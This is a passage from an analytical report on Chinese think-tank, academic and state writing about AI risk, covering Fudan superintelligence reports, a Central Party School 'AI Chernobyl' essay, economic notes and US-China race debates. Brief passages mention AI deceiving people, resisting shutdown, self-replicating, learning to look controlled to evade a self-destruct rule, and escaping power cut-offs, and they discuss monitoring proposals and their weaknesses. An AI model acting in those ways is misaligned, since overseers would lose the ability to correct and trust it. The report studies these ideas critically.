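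When a problem threatens the whole trend, these papers tend to predict when it will end. BAAI saw business applications sliding into a "trough of disillusionment" because of poor data and high costs, but predicted a V-shaped recovery in the second half of 2026. CAICT's *“人工智能+消费”发展研究报告* (2026), on AI and consumer spending, divides the future into three successive stages. Both describe a single path and leave open only how far along it China has travelled.

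In its outlook for 2026, CCID's *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁* (2026) uses three foreign firms' conflicting estimates of annual growth in China's AI market as evidence that growth will be fast. The estimates are 30.6, 41.8 and 47.1 percent, over different periods. If each rate held from 2025 to 2030, the market would grow nearly fourfold, almost sixfold or nearly sevenfold, which would mean quite different futures for an investor or a power company.

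These reports describe dangers more readily when they are abroad. On the same day in November 2025, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies released one blue book on the internet in China and another on the rest of the world. According to Zhang's (2025) summary in Guangming Daily, *《中国互联网发展报告2025》等蓝皮书发布*, China's network defences had improved greatly, while the world volume described an increasingly militarised struggle over cybersecurity. *AI set for faster expansion, 'omni-empowerment' in China* (2025) reports a similarly optimistic forecast for AI in China, with the academy expecting faster expansion, more users and deeper integration with industry.

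These texts are good evidence of what ministries, institutes and large companies are willing to endorse together in a given year. In early 2026 that included agents, robots and world models, and also the claim that some AI models deceive people. A subject's first appearance in these texts shows that it has become respectable, as self-replication and resistance to shutdown apparently had by the time CAICT described them. The texts say much less about what would happen if the defences failed, because ministries and companies commission white papers to learn what to do next, and a warning that there may be nothing left to do would not serve that purpose.

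## Essays and scenarios from think tanks, universities and party schools

Chinese academics write more freely than the industry institutes do about what could go wrong with AI. A group at Fudan University starts from superintelligence, and a doctoral student at the Central Party School starts from Chernobyl. An economist formerly at the school thinks AI could shrink the economy even if it works as intended.

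### Fudan's "minority" view

In April 2025, the same month *AI 2027* came out, a group led by the Fudan philosopher Yang Qingfeng released *超级智能：少数派报告* ("Superintelligence: A Minority Report") at the Shanghai Forum. According to the launch notice reposted on NetEase, they argued that superintelligence was an approaching practical problem, not just science fiction or a product of people's fears. They admitted that few people agreed.

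Five months later, Alibaba's chief executive made superintelligence his company's ultimate goal. Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) answers the charge that superintelligence is hype by pointing out that Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Yoshua Bengio take it seriously. Bengio's view is stronger evidence than Altman's, since Altman runs a company that is trying to build it.

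The sequel, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("The transformation of risk and the ethical response in the age of superintelligence"), came out in July 2026, after Yang presented it in April. CGAIG (2026) describes it as building on the first report. Most of the twelve writers are philosophers or philosophy students. Their advisers include a vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, so someone who works on AI standards has at least seen the ideas.

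### Three assumptions about AI

Yang and colleagues (2026) reject three assumptions they find in most work on AI risk. The first is that AI develops continuously from narrow systems through general ones to superintelligence. The second is that AI and its risks come in levels, as in the European Union's four grades of risk. The third is that AI is a tool.

The strongest objection is to the assumption that AI will develop continuously, because rules written for gradual progress may fail if systems change suddenly. The national safety framework of 2025 had already warned of such a leap. Yang makes the fuller case in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025), published in 中国社会科学 (*Social Sciences in China*). He compares AI's development to a rock that has cracked without splitting apart, and describes three cracks: AI turns from a tool into an agent, then becomes a knower in its own right, and finally changes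 what it means to exist.

Yang's evidence is thin. He cites RT-2, a Google DeepMind robot model that could choose an object to use as a makeshift hammer, as a sign that machines are acquiring some subjectivity. But a system can generalise like this without being a subject. Yang says at the end that the article is philosophical speculation and that he isn't trying to prove that AGI or superintelligence is possible, so the article can't establish that a sudden break will happen either.

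The case against risk levels is weaker. Yang and colleagues point out that the technical standards for the EU's high-risk systems weren't ready in time, and that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to tie the start of the rules to the standards. The delay shows that standards committees are slow, which could be true even if the classification were perfect. Yang and colleagues also say that Concordia AI's framework, which uses yellow and red lines, is good enough for ordinary AI but not for superintelligence.

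Yang and colleagues then return to levels, using a story told by the ancient philosopher Han Fei. The physician Bian Que warns a marquis of an illness in his skin, then his flesh, then his stomach and intestines. The marquis ignores him, and when the illness reaches the marrow, Bian Que flees because nothing can be done. Yang and colleagues match these four stages to ethical guidance, compulsory measures, stricter institutions and law. The advice to act early is sensible, but this is another four-level scale with time added, and it introduces law at the stage Bian Que considered untreatable.

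On the third assumption, the Fudan group differed from the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, whose commentary that same July called for technology always to remain a human tool. The two positions are compatible if *Qiushi* was describing what AI should be and Yang what it might become. In his article, Yang similarly treats the claim that AI plays a supporting role as a statement of how things ought to be, not how they are.

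### Two kinds of "existential" risk

Yang and colleagues next separate 经验性风险 ("empirical risk") from 存在论风险 ("ontological risk"). Empirical risks come from narrow or general AI and include misinformation, hallucination, misuse and deception. Ontological risks come from superintelligence. "Ontological risk" is a safer translation than "existential risk" because 存在论 is the Chinese word for ontology, the study of being, and the category covers changes in how people live and what they are, even if nobody dies.

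In *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Yao Xu and Zhang Ao, also at Fudan, use a different word, 生存性风险, which is closer to the usual English meaning. They write that such risk depends on AGI or superintelligence, which still faces obstacles, and that it could end in human extinction, partly through changes in warfare and the climate. But they also say that existential risk in its present state mostly comes from AI with mistaken goals and has already caused problems with algorithms and employment, which stretches the term well beyond extinction. Their main remedy is the Party formula of coordinating development and security. A count of discussions of "existential risk" in translated Chinese articles could therefore combine extinction, unemployment and a change in the nature of being.

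The Fudan group's definition of superintelligence is unusual too. It requires a system to have first-person experience and self-awareness, and to be able to preserve itself and act autonomously. By this definition, a machine that outperformed humans at nearly all cognitive work but felt nothing wouldn't count, although it could be just as dangerous. Regulators also couldn't apply the definition, because nobody has a reliable test for experience.

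### Bubbles, globes and foam

Yang and colleagues describe ontological risk using ideas from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who argues that people always live inside shared spaces that shape them. He calls intimate pairs, such as a mother and child, "bubbles", nations and religious communities "globes", and modern society a "foam" of people who are connected and isolated at once. The Fudan group thinks people and AI are creating new spaces of this kind, and calls the dangers inside them 球状风险, "spherical risk".

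Their example is Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and died by suicide about two months later. His father sued Google. They write, without citing a source, that the chatbot drew him into a love story and cut him off from the real world.

The general point is good. This kind of harm builds up over weeks of conversation, as the user's beliefs and desires change, so a test that checks answers one at a time could miss it. But Sloterdijk's spheres add little to the explanation, because they name the relationship without predicting which users are in danger or showing when a company should step in.

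The case also undermines the group's division of risks. Gemini was not a superintelligence, and the group describes the AI in such relationships as unconscious and incapable of responsibility. If an ordinary chatbot can create the kind of risk the group attributes only to superintelligence, regulators can start addressing it now with ordinary rules. China's regulators did so in July 2026 with the rules on humanlike AI services.

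### How the contract would work

Yang and colleagues want to replace one-way control of machines with 智能契约, an "intelligent contract". They distinguish it from blockchain "smart contracts", which execute automatically and can't interpret an ambiguous situation. They take the idea of blame from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. A contract would give the public grounds to blame a harmful AI system, along with its developers and investors. Blaming the developers is a familiar kind of liability and could work today, but it is less clear what blaming the machine would achieve.

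Their engineering plan has five steps:

1. The system monitors its own interactions.
2. It measures "moral friction" by comparing its predictions with those of a reference model.
3. If two instructions conflict, it isolates the contradiction and suspends the decision.
4. A committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public decides what to do.
5. The decision becomes a new rule for the system.

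Step 3 uses four-valued logic, an existing technique that adds "both" and "neither" to "true" and "false". In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a system told to enter a house to save a life and also to stay out to protect privacy could justify any action. With four-valued logic, the system can mark the conflicting instructions "both" and stop reasoning from them. But if the house is on fire, waiting for the committee means obeying the privacy rule, and Yang and colleagues give no default for emergencies.

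The friction measure in step 2 is mostly a metaphor. The sample code takes each small piece of text, calculates how much worse the live model predicts it than the reference model does, and adds up the differences. A total above 0.5 triggers an audit. If the average difference were, say, 0.01, the total would pass 0.5 after about 50 pieces of text, a short paragraph on any subject. A smooth, predictable lie might never trigger an audit. The code measures only how poorly the live model predicts the text compared with the reference model, and moral conflict is one of many things that can make text hard to predict.

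The reference examples come from two public datasets that together contain about 330,000 human preferences. Zeng Yi's doubts about human feedback also apply here. Yang and colleagues plan to start in areas such as hospitals and finance and expand worldwide within three years. They want the system to catch more than 90 percent of conflicts, but checking that figure would require finding the conflicts it missed.

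A table elsewhere in the report sorts ethical issues by their effect on innovation, with the ultimate aim of making China strong in science and technology. Value alignment appears beside privacy, among the problems that engineers can solve and that won't cause a social crisis. If that is true, superintelligence is much less alarming than the rest of the report suggests.

### An equal vote for a superintelligence

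The contract's main institution is 伦理学家AI, the "ethicist AI", modelled on Bengio's proposal for a "scientist AI". Yang and colleagues imagine it in a society with three kinds of people. Some have merged their thinking with AI through brain-computer interfaces. "Contract watchers" hold the encryption keys and the right to inspect AI systems. A third group refuses enhancement and lives in "ecological reserves".

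The ethicist AI first maps moral opinion. Judgments about theft might form one cluster across cultures, while judgments about abortion form two, and the contract should accommodate both. The AI then uses game theory to settle conflicts. In the report's example, a hospital treats young patients first in 80 percent of cases and old patients first in 20 percent, with some compensation for the old. Yang and colleagues call this a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. But they don't say what each party gains or loses, so readers can't derive the 80–20 split.

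Its third job is to simulate crises, such as contact with aliens, and to call everyone to renegotiate if the contract breaks down. A superintelligence would have the same vote in the negotiations as a person in a reserve. This contradicts the engineering plan, which gives the human committee the final decision.

The paper argues that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command, which a superintelligence far stronger than humans would have no reason to obey. But a superintelligence that lost an equal vote would have no reason to respect the result either. Thomas Hobbes, whom the paper also cites, solved this problem with a sovereign powerful enough to punish whoever broke the agreement. Here the superintelligence is both the strongest party and the one most able to break the agreement. The proposal would also need to specify how many votes a superintelligence gets after it copies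 itself.

Yang's 2025 article goes further, borrowing the "leap of faith" from Søren Kierkegaard's discussion of Abraham to suggest that people may have no choice but to trust a superintelligence unconditionally. That would leave them little to negotiate with. Yang and colleagues concede in their conclusion that a superintelligence might reinterpret every line of the contract, and they hope the contract can be revised. Suspending a decision and asking a human is a reasonable procedure for today's AI agents, which people can still stop.

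### Planning against an AI "Chernobyl"

*From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (Weng, 2025) applies 底线思维 (bottom-line thinking) to AI. Weng Chunlu published its proposals in mid-2025, when he was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. He uses the term AI "Chernobyl" for an extreme disaster in which a product of modernisation blocks modernisation itself.

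Ordinary risk management, Weng argues, covers two stages, the process by which a danger develops and its result. He adds the source of the danger at the beginning and a further process at the end, because harm continues after the accident. Each link between stages gets its own principle:

| Link | Principle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source to process | Transparency | Outside auditors trace how an algorithm reached its decision |
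| Process to result | Prevention | Operators prepare for the worst case and keep backups |
| Result to later process | Blocking | Developers answer for harms passed to later generations |

Weng's work, in the last row, is the most original. He worries that a future AI might decrypt and abuse the biometric data companies collect today, and that replacing workers could break down the way labour is organised within a century. He wants industrial robots to leave some steps to human workers, and suggests minimum shares of human work in kindergartens and restaurants.

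He tells planners to design for the worst case and treat extreme scenarios as certain, even if they are statistically improbable. Critical systems would have a physical cut-off that works independently of their software. A city would keep a simple offline program to run its water and electricity if the main AI failed. Any model able to write code by itself would face a monthly audit, and its developers would be liable for life for extreme harm. If one region detected an extreme danger, authorities could freeze the same functions in similar systems worldwide.

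The cut-off and the offline program are good engineering, whatever one thinks about superintelligence. The monthly audit would cover practically every leading model by late 2026, which makes it much broader than it may have looked in 2025. The global freeze would require China to let its systems be disabled because of a discovery made abroad, and Weng doesn't say who would make the decision.

Treating every worst case as certain avoids arguments over probabilities that nobody can estimate well. But a regulator who can afford to prepare for only three of ten possible disasters has to choose among them, partly by how likely each one is. Bottom-line thinking is most useful when a precaution is cheap or, like the offline program, protects against several disasters at once.

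Weng's safety threshold fits the method less well. He defines it as the point up to which humans can still control a system's risks, and wants it to adjust continuously to the system's internal state, its surroundings and past incidents. This "breathing" boundary is meant to balance safety against efficiency. But a threshold that can move for the sake of efficiency is much less of a bottom line, and Weng sets no minimum for it.

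He also wants AI to carry the stamp 失控即自毁, "loss of control means self-destruction", so that it will restrain itself. But a system that understood the threat might instead learn to look controlled. In his conclusion, he suggests that some people in critical jobs live entirely apart from AI, like the "Wallfacers" in Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* novels, so that no machine can learn how they think. The article isn't Party policy, but it shows that someone at the Central Party School could publish on the collapse of human control more than a year before *Qiushi*'s warning.

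### The world after general intelligence

ShanghaiTech University's *通用智能相变后的宏观格局与机遇* (2026), a note on the "landscape and opportunities" after general intelligence, describes a series of "phase changes" that each make something scarce abundant. It credits the web with doing this for information in 1995, ChatGPT for knowledge in November 2022, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Code for cognition on 24 November 2025. It forecasts a fourth change, for physical work, in about five years, in "203X". All three past changes come from American software, a fact the note treats as unremarkable.

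The note also says that the cost of advanced cognition is becoming fixed, so that each extra task costs almost nothing. It reports that the price of running models has fallen by more than 98 percent, while companies such as Uber and Amazon used up a year's AI budget within months. It explains this with the Jevons paradox, in which a cheaper resource attracts so much extra use that total spending rises. After a 98 percent price cut, spending rises only if use grows more than fiftyfold. But a company whose bill grows with every task is still paying a marginal cost, however small, so its costs are not fixed.

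In the note's next scenario, AI needs more energy than the Earth's surface can supply, so people put computing centres in orbit with their own solar power. After that, nobody can stop a rogue AI by cutting its power. People could avoid this loss of control by not launching such a system, but the note presents the move to orbit as a physical necessity. It says the last line of defence will be human nature and the rule "always choose kindness". Kind people can still build a machine that behaves badly, so the rule doesn't solve the technical problem.

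### Can AI cut incomes faster than it creates them?

A second note, ShanghaiTech University's *AI 对经济的影响、制度设计和经济学范式改变* (2026), sets out the debate over whether AI that improves itself will produce explosive growth or whether "weak links", the slow steps that remain, will hold growth back. For example, if a drug takes four years of laboratory research and six years of trials, it would still take six years to develop even if AI made the research instantaneous.

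Zhou Tianyong, a former deputy director of the Central Party School's research office, asks who will have the money to buy what AI produces. In an essay of 3 September 2026, he argues that machinery and electricity made mass production possible, whereas platforms and AI mainly cut the cost of labour, buildings and equipment. Because these costs are other people's incomes, he argues, AI will support growth only if it creates more income than it removes in wages, rents and returns on capital.

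The following figures are invented. A company sells services worth 100 million yuan a year, introduces AI and cuts its prices by 15 percent:

| Who receives the money | Before AI (million yuan) | After AI (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 70 | 30 |
| Landlords | 15 | 5 |
| Equipment owners | 15 | 5 |
| AI supplier, its staff and owners | 0 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 85 |

The old recipients lose 60 million and the new ones gain 45 million, so the company's case falls 15 million short of Zhou's condition. But customers have saved the same amount, and if they spend it elsewhere, it becomes someone else's income and the gap closes. The condition therefore has to apply to the whole economy, because a single company's accounts can't show whether AI has reduced incomes overall.

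Zhou's argument about the concentration of the gains is stronger. If the company keeps its old prices and the AI supplier receives the full 60 million, total income is unchanged. But if the people who lost the money used to spend 90 percent of it, and the supplier's owners spend 40 percent, consumption falls from 54 million to 24 million. The economy avoids a shortage of demand only if someone invests the unspent money or the state redistributes it. Zhou doesn't expect the owners to share it voluntarily, or expect much help from government budgets, which already have to cover debt, pensions and healthcare.

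He draws too sharp a contrast with earlier revolutions. Factory machines also replaced workers, as he acknowledges, and made goods cheaper. His remedies, such as giving farmers land they can trade and lifting restrictions on business, fit his long-standing interest in market reform. They might be good policies whether or not he is right about AI.

Yin, Miao and Sun (2024) reach a less gloomy result, using a model of the Chinese economy and data on industrial robots. They find that as AI spreads, labour's share of income keeps falling but wages still rise, because the economy grows enough to make up for the smaller share. For example, workers with 60 percent of an economy of 100 receive 60, while workers with half of an economy of 150 receive 75. But the model describes the long run, and the full gains come only after AI has spread widely, so Zhou could be right about the years before then.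 Zhou also doubts that retraining can happen quickly enough.

In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, Cai Fang, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, accepts that disruption is coming. He wants the state to respond with better welfare and changes to household registration, the system that ties many public services to a person's official home. Zhou and Cai disagree more about whether the government can afford to cushion the disruption than about the danger itself.

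### Is there a Chinese *AI 2027*?

None of these texts is a dated story with branching endings. The ShanghaiTech note and the Tengchong scientists' *Tech Predictions and Future Visions 2049* give dates but follow a single path. Yang and colleagues describe a future society without saying when it arrives. An ethicist AI in that society runs crisis simulations, but the paper doesn't present any itself. A Chinese institute may still have written a dated, branching story, perhaps only for officials.

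Censorship can't be the only explanation for the gap, because writing about catastrophe did get published. Weng wrote about the breakdown of human control, and Yang's article discusses the end of human life. A mainland author would find it much harder to copy *AI 2027*'s portrait of a Chinese leader making fateful decisions.

Professional habits probably also matter. *AI 2027* rests on separate numerical forecasts, which philosophers and lawyers don't usually make. Academic journals are more likely to publish a paper that offers a new concept, such as "spherical risk" or "four-stage avoidance", than one that tells a month-by-month story. Official readers want proposals, as they do from the white papers, and each of the longer essays ends with a remedy, which can be as simple as kindness.

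Foreign scenarios may also reduce the need for Chinese ones. On 23 February 2026, the American firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo from the future about AI's economic damage. Within a week, Yao and Liu (2026) at Fudan responded in *The Paradox of Productivity Reconstruction in the AI Era*, calling the scenario extreme but internally coherent. They could discuss a frightening future without their own institute publishing a dated forecast.

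A scenario that covers only the economy, or is set in an invented country, would avoid the problem of portraying China's leaders. If Chinese institutes seldom write those either, habit and incentives explain the scarcity of scenarios better than that problem does.

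## How Chinese texts answer the US–China race narrative

Chinese authors respond to the American story of a race to superintelligence in different ways. Two scholars in Shanghai argue that the story rests on a misleading comparison with nuclear weapons. Alibaba and the State Council accept that China has rivals, but compete mostly over who uses AI and whose models people build on. Two teachers of senior officers write in the army's newspaper that AGI could transform war, and warn that an enemy could use it in a surprise attack.

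### Two errors in the nuclear analogy

In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), who teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, object to comparing AI with nuclear technology, a comparison common abroad. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison wanted to use lessons from nuclear arms control to prevent an AI arms race. In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for an AI regulator similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Su and Jia think such proposals make two mistakes.

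They call the first the "disruptive-technology error" (颠覆性技术误区). Nuclear technology and AI look alike because each stood out from the other technologies of its time, but they may have little else in common. The tallest building of 1900 and the tallest today also share that distinction, which tells an engineer nothing about how to build either. Su and Jia describe three differences:

- **Production.** Nuclear technology came out of secret, tightly controlled laboratories. AI relies heavily on open-source work, and nobody can list all its uses in advance.
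- **Risk.** Nuclear regulators know what the danger is, even if they don't know where all of it is. With AI, regulators and developers share a "common ignorance" (共同无知) of what harm to expect.
- **Control.** A central authority can guard nuclear material, whereas AI already falls under a patchwork of national and international rules.

If governments treat AI like the atomic bomb anyway, Su and Jia expect them to restrict open models and perhaps spend so much on AI that they miss the next important technology.

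The nuclear comparison works better for the most advanced models than Su and Jia allow. Training one takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which very few companies can make. Su and Jia themselves note that computing power became a bottleneck with large language models. They also want regulators to control the components through which AI spreads, not the finished products. Nuclear inspectors do much the same with uranium, and American export controls do it with chips. Shared ignorance about what might go wrong is also a poor reason for lighter rules, because it leaves regulators unable to promise that the harm will be minor.

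The second mistake is the "Cold War error" (冷战误区). The United States and the Soviet Union hardly traded with each other and led opposing blocs, while China and the United States depend on each other economically in a world with several other powers. The fright of the Cuban missile crisis also built support for nuclear arms control, and as of 2025 AI had had no such crisis. Su and Jia see Cold War thinking in the American export rules of January 2025, which barred China from advanced chips and model weights. They reply that even if DeepSeek doesn't prove that China has overcome the controls, anyone can download its model.

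These differences are real, but economic ties haven't stopped the chip restrictions. Washington tightened them again on 16 November 2026, three days before a summit, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). DeepSeek's open release gives others a finished model but not the chips needed to train the next one. The point about Cuba is also out of date. The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026 was far smaller than the Cuban missile crisis, but two months later Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, much as Washington and Moscow did with a hotline in 1963.

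Su and Jia observe that the nuclear powers of the Cold War could compete and still share an interest in keeping the weapons from others, which has become a useful precedent. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent now hopes for something similar, suggesting that talks with China could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

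Su and Jia are more persuasive about motives. They accuse American hawks of using the Cold War analogy to support policies they already want, and people often do choose historical analogies for that reason. But rejecting the analogy can also support a policy. The Chinese government wants fewer chip controls, and a state fund paid for some of Su and Jia's research.

### A contest over users

Su and Jia's argument also supports a different account of the rivalry, in which a country could come second in building the best model and still gain more from AI if its factories and offices used it better. According to a long-standing theory in international relations, a country gains power by mastering a leading technology before others do. According to newer research they cite, the technology also has to spread through the economy, which can be slow. Electrification, for example, took about 50 years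 to raise productivity.

The State Council's "AI+" plan, which sets targets for adoption, is the main official text of this kind. Alibaba gave the shortest statement of the international side when it said, according to Johnson, that it wanted its Qwen models to become an open "Android for the AI era". Phone makers around the world adopted Android because it was free and good enough, and Google made its money elsewhere. An open model appeals in a similar way to governments and companies that can't afford to train their own, which is one reason Chinese officials often call AI an international public good. In July 2026, Shanghai hosted the signing of an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization.

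Some figures suggest that the strategy is working. OhmyNews's *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가* (2026) reports usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. In the week to 6 September, Chinese models processed 56.7 trillion of the service's 115 trillion tokens (small pieces of text), about 49 percent, and were ahead of American models for the 19th week in a row. But these figures leave out developers who go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers. They also measure text processed rather than money spent, which favours cheap models. As reported, they don't show where the users are, so they aren't evidence of influence in developing countries.

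This contest is also hard to separate from the one over the best models. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "distilling" American models on an industrial scale, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the charge had no basis in fact or law and that companies everywhere use distillation. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted, but said it was ready to talk. If the accusation is true, some of the cheap models winning users depend on the expensive models they compete with.

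How much adoption matters depends on how AI develops. If AI spreads slowly, as electricity did, whoever uses it best could gain the most. If it begins to improve itself quickly and the leader's advantage becomes permanent, as Aschenbrenner expected, having a large share of developers in 2026 won't help much.

### AGI in the army's newspaper

*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, published in the *PLA Daily* in January 2025, comes closest to a Chinese version of the race narrative. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng wrote it at the College of Joint Operations of the National Defense University, which answers directly to the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. Hu has written more than ten books, and Xi personally signed an order honouring him. By 2020, Hu's audio course on the science of war had more than 33 million plays on the army's education platform. Hu's clear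 influence as a teacher doesn't make the article policy. It appeared on page 7, in a column on "intelligentized" warfare that had already run to more than 70 instalments by April 2023.

Rong and Hu begin by arguing that AI does more than improve existing weapons. They recall that many countries once expected too much of cyberweapons, but think AGI is different because it would also speed up science. This argument is close to Aschenbrenner's, and if it is right, AGI would matter much more to an army than a better targeting system.

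Rong and Hu doubt that AGI would make war rarer. Some scholars hope it would, because many wars begin when governments misjudge each other's strength, and AGI could give them better information. Rong and Hu respond that a commander with an apparently brilliant adviser may become overconfident. They add that if AGI makes attack easier than defence, each side has a reason to strike first because it expects the other to.

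They see a similar problem with using AGI as the ultimate deterrent. An AGI that isn't allowed to fire weapons is a much weaker threat, but if a state allows it to, a machine decides who lives and dies. They cite wargames in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, and ask whether people could control a system more capable than themselves.

Su and Jia think that AI spreads more easily than nuclear technology, and conclude that nuclear-style controls won't suit it. Rong and Hu also think it spreads more easily, and expect countries to rush immature weapons onto the battlefield and start a new arms race. Both pairs could be right, in which case the weapons would be dangerous and hard to control.

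The article urges officers to study AGI so that China doesn't fall behind, to strengthen supervision of it, and to guard against an adversary's surprise attack, but it doesn't call for China to build AGI first. Ye Chaoyang, the editor who wrote the afterword, goes further, saying that nobody can halt technological development and that whoever sees where it is going will be better placed to win. A reader who accepts this has little reason to consider a slowdown. But according to the article's English translator, the army's writing on AI has since moved on to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek.

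### The September calls to slow down

Global Times at first covered American fears of AI without objecting to them. On 10 September 2026 it reported that three Anthropic researchers thought uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The passage translated in David Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* does not mock the warning.

The tone changed two days later, when Dario Amodei published his essay calling for the industry to slow down. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*, he made a larger American lead over China a condition of slowing down. He wanted to ban sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese companies from using computing power in foreign data centres, and act against distillation. He thought these measures could widen the lead considerably within three to five years. He also wanted Washington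 to discuss AI safety with Beijing.

On 13 September Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War script" full of clauses for containing China. Two days later it accused him of using national security to protect a technological monopoly. The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also complained that some countries cite national security when they deny others advanced technology. Chen's complaint appeared in a magazine the same weekend as Amodei's essay, but he had probably written it earlier, about the chip controls in general.

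A reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about both the call to slow down and Amodei's claim that Chinese leadership in AI would endanger American security. In the ministry's first reply, on 14 September, its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that 散播各种威胁叙事 ("spreading all kinds of threat narratives") was in nobody's interest. He could have meant the threat from AI or the threat from China, but in the same sentence he criticised confrontation and "vicious competition", which fits the second better. The reply is easy to misread as a dismissal of warnings about AI itself. Xinhua's headline changed the phrase to 人工智能威胁叙事 ("AI threat narratives"), and a columnist in The Straits Times wrote that China had rebuffed "fearmongering" about AI destroying humanity.

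His reply the next day supports this reading. When a reporter asked for more detail and mentioned biological weapons, Guo repeated, almost word for word, Xi's July call for faster action against loss of control. According to Xinhua, he added that Chinese departments had issued version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework the day before, with an updated classification of risks. He objected to letting a few countries or companies set the rules and wanted the United Nations as the main forum. The ministry wasn't dismissing the danger from AI, but it didn't accept a slower pace either.

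China's suspicion that a slowdown would freeze the American lead has some basis, since Amodei wanted to widen that lead. But OhmyNews points out that Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly endorsed a slower pace without endorsing the measures against China. Anthropic would benefit from restrictions on Chinese rivals, but its proposal would slow its own models too, so commercial motives alone don't show whether the suspicion is right.

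President Trump rejected the idea the same week because he thought it could make the United States lose its lead. After meeting Xi later that month, he said of the Chinese, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. So Beijing and Washington each suspected the other of using talk of safety to get ahead. When Amodei and Altman returned to the subject in November, Gao Wen and other Chinese scientists also objected.

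Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, offered a fairer test than the state media did. He told Lianhe Zaobao that Amodei's measures could have legitimate grounds in security and intellectual property, but would become competition policy if people judged them by how much they delayed Chinese AI. He suggested starting with limited risks that neither side wants and both can verify. A ban on chip sales would be hard to defend by that standard, because it slows Chinese safety research along with everything else. A shared rule on testing whether models can help with biological weapons would be much easier to defend.

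### Is China racing to AGI?

Foreign analysts disagree about whether the race exists. In June 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called it "the most dangerous fiction". He found little evidence that the Chinese state was directing an effort to build AGI, and thought the race narrative served Western companies. According to a summary by the *PLA Daily* article's translator, Kyle Chan of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, reached a similar view in February 2026. Chan found that Chinese policy documents rarely mention AGI, although the founders of companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu say openly that they want to build it.

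Johnson argued the opposite for the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025, because he sees frontier research and adoption as a single strategy. He traces AGI back to the 2017 plan in which the State Council called for research on 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. This phrase can plausibly be translated as "mathematical models and theory of data-driven artificial general intelligence", since it describes basic research. But calling for mathematical research is very different from racing to build AGI.

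His local examples vary in quality. In December 2023, more than 120 companies entered a competition in Inner Mongolia for applications of 通用人工智能, and more than 300 teams took part in a similar one in Anhui. AGI did not exist in 2023, so the competitions were almost certainly for general-purpose AI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is much better evidence, because it does pursue human-like general intelligence with state money.

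Xi didn't mention AGI at the Politburo's study session in April 2025, and the analysts draw opposite conclusions from this. Chan takes the omission as a sign that AGI isn't a priority. Johnson calls the session a "tacit endorsement" of AGI, because Xi wanted China to win the advantage across all of AI. It is hard to imagine a speech that would count against Johnson's view if one that leaves AGI out counts as endorsing it.

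Part of the disagreement is about what "racing" means. A government can pay for AGI research without thinking that it must get there first, just as it can pay for fusion research. The published record supports Johnson's claim that the Chinese state backs some work on AGI. It doesn't show the urgency that a race requires. Several kinds of evidence could change that:

- **A clear target.** A central document could define AGI, give it a budget and set a date or a level of capability.
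- **Control of chips.** The state could take computing power from companies and give it to one project, as the Chinese leader does in *AI 2027*.
- **Secrecy.** Leading laboratories could stop releasing open models, and their researchers could stop publishing.
- **Urgent buying.** Chinese companies could buy every advanced chip they can legally get.

On the last two points, the evidence in late 2026 was mostly against a race. Chinese companies were still releasing strong open models, which a government racing for a decisive secret would have good reason to stop. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence, as it tried to build its own chip industry (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Ordering so few makes much more sense if China wants to be independent in ten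 years than if it expects the race to be over in three.

Bessent isn't a neutral source on this. Chinese companies could also have been renting better chips abroad, a practice the American rules of 16 November were meant to restrict. Secret military work, which Ó hÉigeartaigh had no way to see, could undermine the whole argument. The *PLA Daily* article shows that some people in the military were thinking about AGI, but not that anyone was building it.

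### What the two governments agreed in 2026

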